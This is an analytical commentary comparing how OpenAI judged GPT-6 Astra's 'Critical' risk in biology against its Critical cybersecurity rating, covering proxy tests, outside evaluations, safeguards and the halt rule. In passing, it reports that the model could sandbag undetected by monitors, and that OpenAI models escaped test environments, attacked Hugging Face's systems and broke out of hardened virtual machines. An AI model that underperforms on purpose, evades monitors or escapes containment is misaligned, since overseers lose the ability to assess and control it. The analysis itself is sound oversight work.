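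If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over mutations, as is usual, the threshold of 9.40 corresponds to giving a typical observed mutation a probability of about 1 in 12,000. The helpful-only Astra gave it about 1 in 290,000, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1 in 85,000. Astra did worse than its predecessor, possibly because this measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes. OpenAI did not publish the score for treating every mutation as equally likely, so it is unclear whether either model did better than that.

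### Measured experts and surveyed experts

The thresholds for High are based on the scores of people who took the tests, so readers can see that Astra outscored most virologists on the virology questions.

No such comparison exists for the Critical tests. OpenAI set the AAV threshold using guidance from experts inside and outside the company. For the other three, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called all four thresholds preliminary, said the three new ones were hard to set, and expected to change them as it learned more. It did not publish the survey questions or how much the experts disagreed.

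The phage–plasmid threshold has a firmer basis than the others because OpenAI also built a statistical baseline for it, using the mutations that recurred in other runs of the experiment. Astra apparently saw data only from the run it was predicting, so the baseline had information that Astra lacked. Astra's failure to match the baseline is therefore weaker evidence of poor understanding than the gap in scores suggests.

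Expert scores would be especially useful for these tests because Critical concerns what an expert could do with a model's help. If a good protein scientist with the usual software scored 0.25 on SHP2, Astra's 0.40 would be a substantial improvement, even though it is below the threshold. If the scientist scored 0.70, Astra would have little to offer. In the Astra card, OpenAI described the expert clause as being about whether a model can "uplift" an expert, while the framework says "enable". Under either wording, a test of the model alone cannot measure how much it helps an expert.

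### What harmless proxies can show

None of the four tests involves making a dangerous agent, and OpenAI said that they are stand-ins. Under the standard Luca Righetti applied to the o1 tests, a model's clear failure on a test helps rule out a dangerous capability only if the test is clearly easier than the real task.

OpenAI similarly argued that a low score on SHP2 may indicate limited Critical capability, because the model gets half the answers and only has to fill in the rest, which is more constrained than inventing something new. The AAV test also gives the model much more data than someone designing a truly new agent would usually have.

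In other respects the tests are harder than the real task. An expert with a laboratory can try many candidates, so even moderately accurate predictions could save the expert a lot of work by narrowing the choice. The expert could also make predictions with specialized software and use the language model for ideas, interpretation or help running that software. A low score on numerical prediction is weak evidence of how useful the model would be in those roles.

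The tests also leave out most of the bottlenecks that OpenAI has identified for monitoring. To prepare for a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI is developing four detailed scenarios and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. From this work, it identified five bottlenecks: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. All four Critical tests concern novel design. The High tests give some evidence about wet-lab assistance, and Astra did well on most of them. The Astra card has no biological test of creative ideation, operational assistance or laboratory automation, and the untested synthesis clause depends on automation.

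Testing one bottleneck is enough if nobody can get past it without the model's help. It is reasonable to assume that novices need help with design, but less reasonable to assume this of experts, some of whom may be able to do the design themselves but need help with something else.

OpenAI ruled out Critical entirely on the basis of low scores, which is a serious weakness in principle because Astra can underperform on purpose. In separate tests, OpenAI instructed the model to do so and found that it could avoid being caught, even by monitors built to detect this. Deliberate underperformance is still an unlikely explanation for these results. OpenAI observed the ability when it asked for it, and reported no sign of it in the biology tests. GPT-5.6 Sol also had similar scores on two of the four Critical tests and a lower one on SHP2.

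Based on the tests, Astra probably could not design a dangerous new agent largely by itself. The tests provide much less evidence about what a skilled biologist could do with it over several months.

### If Astra had crossed one threshold

One passing score would not automatically have made Astra Critical, because the Safety Advisory Group would have had to interpret the result. OpenAI has not said how many Critical tests a model must pass before its grade changes, or whether some tests count more than others.

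OpenAI treated Astra as High after it passed three of four tests, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't require a model to pass every one. But precaution is much less disruptive at High, where OpenAI already had the required safeguards, than at Critical, where it would have to halt development until it had specified suitable ones. The group would therefore have a strong reason to ask for a deeper investigation before acting on a single score.

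The AAV test is the most likely to force such a decision, because the models are only about 0.07 below its threshold. Passing it would be one of the less alarming results, since better packaging of a gene therapy virus has obvious medical uses and a model might close the gap through better statistics or a faster computer. A high score on coronavirus cell entry would be more worrying, because it would mean the model could predict which animals' cells a poorly known virus can enter.

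OpenAI could also respond to a pass by revising the threshold, which might be justified because it has called the figures preliminary from the start. But a threshold that moves after a model crosses it provides little protection, and without measured expert scores, outsiders would struggle to judge OpenAI's reasons for the change. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing in advance what it would do if a model passed one test or two.

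### SecureBio's evaluation

SecureBio tested several versions of Astra before release, with OpenAI's safety classifiers switched off for the capability tests. According to OpenAI's summary in the card, performance was strong overall, with gains in some areas and none in others.

Astra scored 57.8% on the virology questions, the highest SecureBio had seen. It did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on World-Class Biology (61.6% against 67.6%). These scores come from a pre-release version that still refused some questions, and they exclude those questions. Excluding them could raise or lower a model's score, depending on whether they were harder or easier than the rest.

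Astra improved more on longer tasks. In one test, models must rebuild AI tools for biology from the scientific papers that describe them. Across six tasks, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of this gain is uncertain because in July OpenAI reported 85% for a non-refusing version of GPT-5.6, presumably on a different selection of tasks or with a different set-up.

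The result most relevant to Critical came from a protein design task. Both versions of Astra that SecureBio tested produced usable designs within the limits on time and computing power. No model SecureBio had previously tested had done this. OpenAI's own Critical tests no longer ask models to design anything, so they could not have detected this advance. Designing a protein on a computer is still far from creating a dangerous agent. On a task closer to misuse, the helpful-only Astra scored almost exactly the same as its predecessor, and SecureBio's experts could not say whether its best answer would work in practice.

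SecureBio had already raised the question of expert users in July. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* described the model as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks and excellent at protein design workflows. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, although it had important weaknesses in judgment and communication. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 was below Critical, because an expert can get substantial help from a model without becoming able to create a highly dangerous new threat.

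### The safeguards that came with the grade

Because OpenAI kept Astra at High, it designed Astra's biological safeguards mainly to stop a novice who keeps asking for help with a known pathogen. OpenAI worries less about one dangerous answer getting through, since it thinks a novice would need repeated, tailored help at many steps. An expert might need only a few good answers, so this reasoning would be less reassuring for a Critical model.

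The training that lowered Astra's test scores also made it safer to release. On OpenAI's most severe biological prompts, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It resisted more than 97% of a fixed set of biological jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted about 10% at best. That comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorized them.

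In SecureBio's test of the safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in six still got an answer. Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Organizations doing sensitive but legitimate research can apply to OpenAI for vetted access with fewer restrictions.

### GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2

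On September 22, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the same card and treated both as High. Each passed only the virology test and TroubleshootingBench, according to the card's scores, which show no adjustment for refusals. GPT-6 Sol missed the tacit knowledge threshold by less than one percentage point.

OpenAI ran the Critical tests on GPT-6 Sol, which stayed below every threshold, but not on Luna. It considered testing Luna unnecessary because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for High. OpenAI was again assuming that the tiers form a ladder, so that a model worse at troubleshooting will also be worse at design.

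GPT-6 Sol's results fit that assumption only loosely. It scored lower than Astra on the virology test and TroubleshootingBench, but slightly higher on two Critical tests, AAV packaging (0.534) and coronavirus cell entry (0.463). The differences are small enough to be noise, and Luna would have needed a very large jump to reach any threshold, so OpenAI was probably right about Luna. The inference would be riskier for a model trained specifically in biology, or once the larger models are close to a threshold.

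OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November 2026. A search found no system card for it, so it is unclear whether OpenAI reran the Critical tests or changed its biological determination.

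## Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity as a comparison

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating in any field. Two days later, it published its conclusion that the same model was below Critical in biology and chemistry. The cybersecurity case is therefore the best guide to what OpenAI accepts as proof of a Critical capability and how it responds to that proof.

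A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many real, critical systems that are hardened (specially protected against attack). It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

### From first warning to release

OpenAI was already under pressure when it tested Astra. Earlier that summer, OpenAI models other than Astra had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

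On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that view the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required.

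On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that it would revise the framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns. The run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

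The release began on September 3. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers followed within days. The lasting restrictions limit what people can do with the model. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to extend this to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked in OpenAI's tests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, Astra completed 2.4% of requests under standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

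### The evidence for Critical

The most important evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system and asked it to find unknown flaws and use them to break in. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or direct the work. Astra could run up to 64 subagents at once.

Astra succeeded against both targets. It needed up to 12 hours for the operating system and 29 hours for the browser. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours.

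An outside evaluation by Irregular, a security company, was less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's finding therefore required judgment. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only two targets in detail. OpenAI also published Irregular's results, which it could have cited as a reason to stay at High, but it chose Critical.

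OpenAI did not explain why its own experts saw Astra succeed on hardened software when Irregular saw no successes. Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "fully hardened", or given Astra less time or fewer subagents. If the test set-up caused the difference, Astra's low scores on the biological tests for Critical may also understate what it can do.

### Two standards of proof

| | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
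|---|---|---|
| Main evidence on Critical | Astra's attacks on real software, supervised by experts | Four prediction tests using harmless laboratory data |
| Closeness to the definition | Astra performed the kind of task that the definition describes | The tests stand in for one of five bottlenecks |
| Pass marks for Critical | None reported | Four, all preliminary |
| OpenAI's response to uncertainty | It restricted work on Astra before reaching a firm finding | It kept the High safeguards |
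| Conclusion | Astra meets Critical | Astra does not need to be treated as Critical |

Differences in the evidence explain some of this contrast. OpenAI had just seen a large jump in cyber capability when it said on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical, whereas Astra's scores on the biological tests for Critical were mostly close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. A company can reasonably want some positive sign of danger before treating a model as Critical, because no set of tests can exclude every possible danger, and acting on every remaining doubt would mean treating all its models as Critical.

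Astra's success at SecureBio's protein design task was some evidence of Critical capability in biology, but much weaker evidence than a successful attack on a browser is in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, OpenAI combined benchmarks with expert tests of the ability itself, but it published no comparable expert study of whether Astra's progress in protein design would help a skilled biologist create something new.

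OpenAI also handled doubt differently at the two biological tiers. It treats uncertainty as counting in favour of a High grade, but it settled on a grade below Critical despite its doubts about the tests. The disruption a Critical grade would cause helps to explain this choice, although missing a dangerous model would also do more harm at that tier.

The Hugging Face incident is a reason to be less confident in the lower grade. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI made that mistake in cybersecurity, where it can test models on the real task. A similar mistake in biology could go unnoticed for longer, because OpenAI cannot safely run the real task and proxy tests might not reveal the mistake.

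### Whether the danger of direct tests justifies the difference

A direct test of the Critical tier in biology would mean asking a model to help create a highly dangerous new agent, then making the agent to see whether the design worked. Nobody should do this, because an accident could cause the catastrophe the framework exists to prevent, and even an untested design could be dangerous if it leaked. OpenAI keeps the details of its biological threat scenarios private for a similar reason, sharing some only with selected outside reviewers.

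Testers in cybersecurity can contain the danger much better than testers in biology. They can attack a copy of a program on an isolated computer, see at once whether the attack works, and tell the software's makers about the flaw. After its tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches and passed the findings to the software's maintainers, so the testing itself made the targets safer. Biology has no equivalent, since a new agent could spread long before anyone had a vaccine.

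This difference justifies using harmless substitutes, but it doesn't make them more informative. If safety forces OpenAI to rely on weaker evidence, its conclusion should be weaker too. The claim that Astra showed no sign of Critical design ability on four proxy tests is well supported, but a finding about the whole tier needs broader evidence.

Safer tests could supply some of that evidence. OpenAI could give experienced protein scientists a difficult but harmless design problem, let half of them use Astra without its refusals, and have a laboratory make and measure the proteins they design. This would come closer to testing the clause on experts, because it would measure how people perform with the model. OpenAI has already tested a model's biological suggestions in a laboratory, using benign material, in its projects with Red Queen Bio and Ginkgo Bioworks. Specialists could also probe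 the model for new ideas without building anything, as Signature Science did with deep research and ChatGPT Agent.

Such studies would be slower than the automated tests, and OpenAI now releases models every few weeks. They would also carry risks, since a method that works on a harmless protein might also work on a harmful one. But OpenAI would not need to run one for every release. It could study its strongest model once or twice a year and check the automated scores against the results.

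### How OpenAI applied the halt rule

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped a lot of work in the summer of 2026, but it did not stop all work on Astra and attributed only some of the interruptions to the Critical tier.

The two-week pause is the best known of them. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it had paused certain training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training systems. The pause included some of Astra's training, and OpenAI then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. However, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune.

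The restrictions of August 7 have a clearer link to the framework. They covered any work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules. By August 18, some training and testing met those rules and could go ahead, while many other jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Because it suspected Critical capability, OpenAI also extended monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

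OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, but these were for future versions of Astra. It restarted the large frontier run four days before it declared the threshold met. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it made the declaration.

Read strictly, the halt rule may never have taken effect. It applies when a model reaches Critical, and by the time OpenAI made that finding, it had already judged the safeguards sufficient for both development and release. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a suspicion, before the rule strictly required it. If the rule did apply from August 7, OpenAI followed it only in part, because some of Astra's development continued while the company was still defining its new security requirements.

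The order of events also meant that the formal finding required OpenAI to give up very little, as when it first treated a model as High in biology. A biological finding would be a harder test of the rule if it came before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI would then have to stop work on a valuable model, which would give it a strong incentive to keep investigating instead of reaching a conclusion.

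### The standard OpenAI published

OpenAI's September 1 announcement contains the closest thing to a public standard for Critical safeguards in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from getting Astra to attack hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. The second requirement covers use within OpenAI as well as by customers.

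OpenAI stated these goals without saying what test results would have been too poor for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, whereas Sol did so 56% of the time without its production safeguards. A fuller Safeguards Report, which remains internal, informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision.

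The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had made the same complaint about the 2025 safeguards for High, finding it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The Astra decision showed that OpenAI considers one set of protections adequate for one model, but it left the level of assurance required for Critical unclear. Outsiders therefore have little basis for predicting OpenAI's next decision.

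OpenAI later published several accounts of its new practices. In late September, it issued early guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing a frontier training run. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company moved training and testing into offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. Those models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and reach the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections at each stage from research to public release.

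None of these documents replaces the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version as of early December 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said the next version would be the real test of whether the emergency measures became permanent requirements. OpenAI has kept using the existing tiers. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has separate sections on tests for Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity.

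### What biology still lacks

OpenAI has not published a safeguards standard for a model that is Critical in biology. In September, it said it was beginning to prepare for such a model. It had used threat scenarios and a workshop to identify bottlenecks, consulted an advisory body called the Frontier Risk Council, and drawn up a longer list of safeguards to consider, which it did not publish.

Some of Astra's protections would also be useful for a model rated Critical in biology and chemistry. Encrypting saved copies of a model makes theft harder whatever the thief wants it for, and isolated training systems would help contain a model that could operate laboratory equipment. Monitoring could also catch a model that pursued a biological project without permission.

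Expert users would be harder to stop, because they would need less help than the novices OpenAI's High safeguards are designed to stop. Giving defenders early access is also less useful than in cybersecurity, where they can patch a flaw before criminals find it. It could help vaccine researchers prepare, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating a browser.

If OpenAI found a model to be Critical in biology before finishing this work, the halt rule would apply in a way it did not for Astra. OpenAI could shorten the halt by choosing the safeguards in advance. Publishing at least the general requirements for those safeguards would also let outside experts find weaknesses before a model was ready for release.

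### The dispute over the preparedness team

Responsibility for this work was disputed in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The team had assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and described the change as streamlining before its initial public offering. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

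OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts agree that different people lead the biological and cyber work, but disagree about whether those people still form one team. Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete view. OpenAI's reply partly answers this, because Jain oversees all three areas, but one executive with several direct reports is a weaker check than a team whose members compare methods every day.

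The formal procedure for biological determinations appears unchanged, since OpenAI said the Safety Advisory Group and its leadership played their usual roles in approving Astra's safeguards in September. The reported reorganization would matter more earlier, when specialists choose the tests and interpret the scores. OpenAI set three of Astra's four biological thresholds partly through internal discussion, so the people in that discussion, whom OpenAI has not identified, had considerable influence over the result.

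Outside scrutiny is growing, but mostly in other areas. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research but not SecureBio, would work inside the company to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

The reorganization cannot explain why OpenAI uses a different standard of proof in biology. OpenAI was already relying on proxy tests in July to place GPT-5.6 below Critical. According to the Financial Times, the team was still intact then but about to be broken up.
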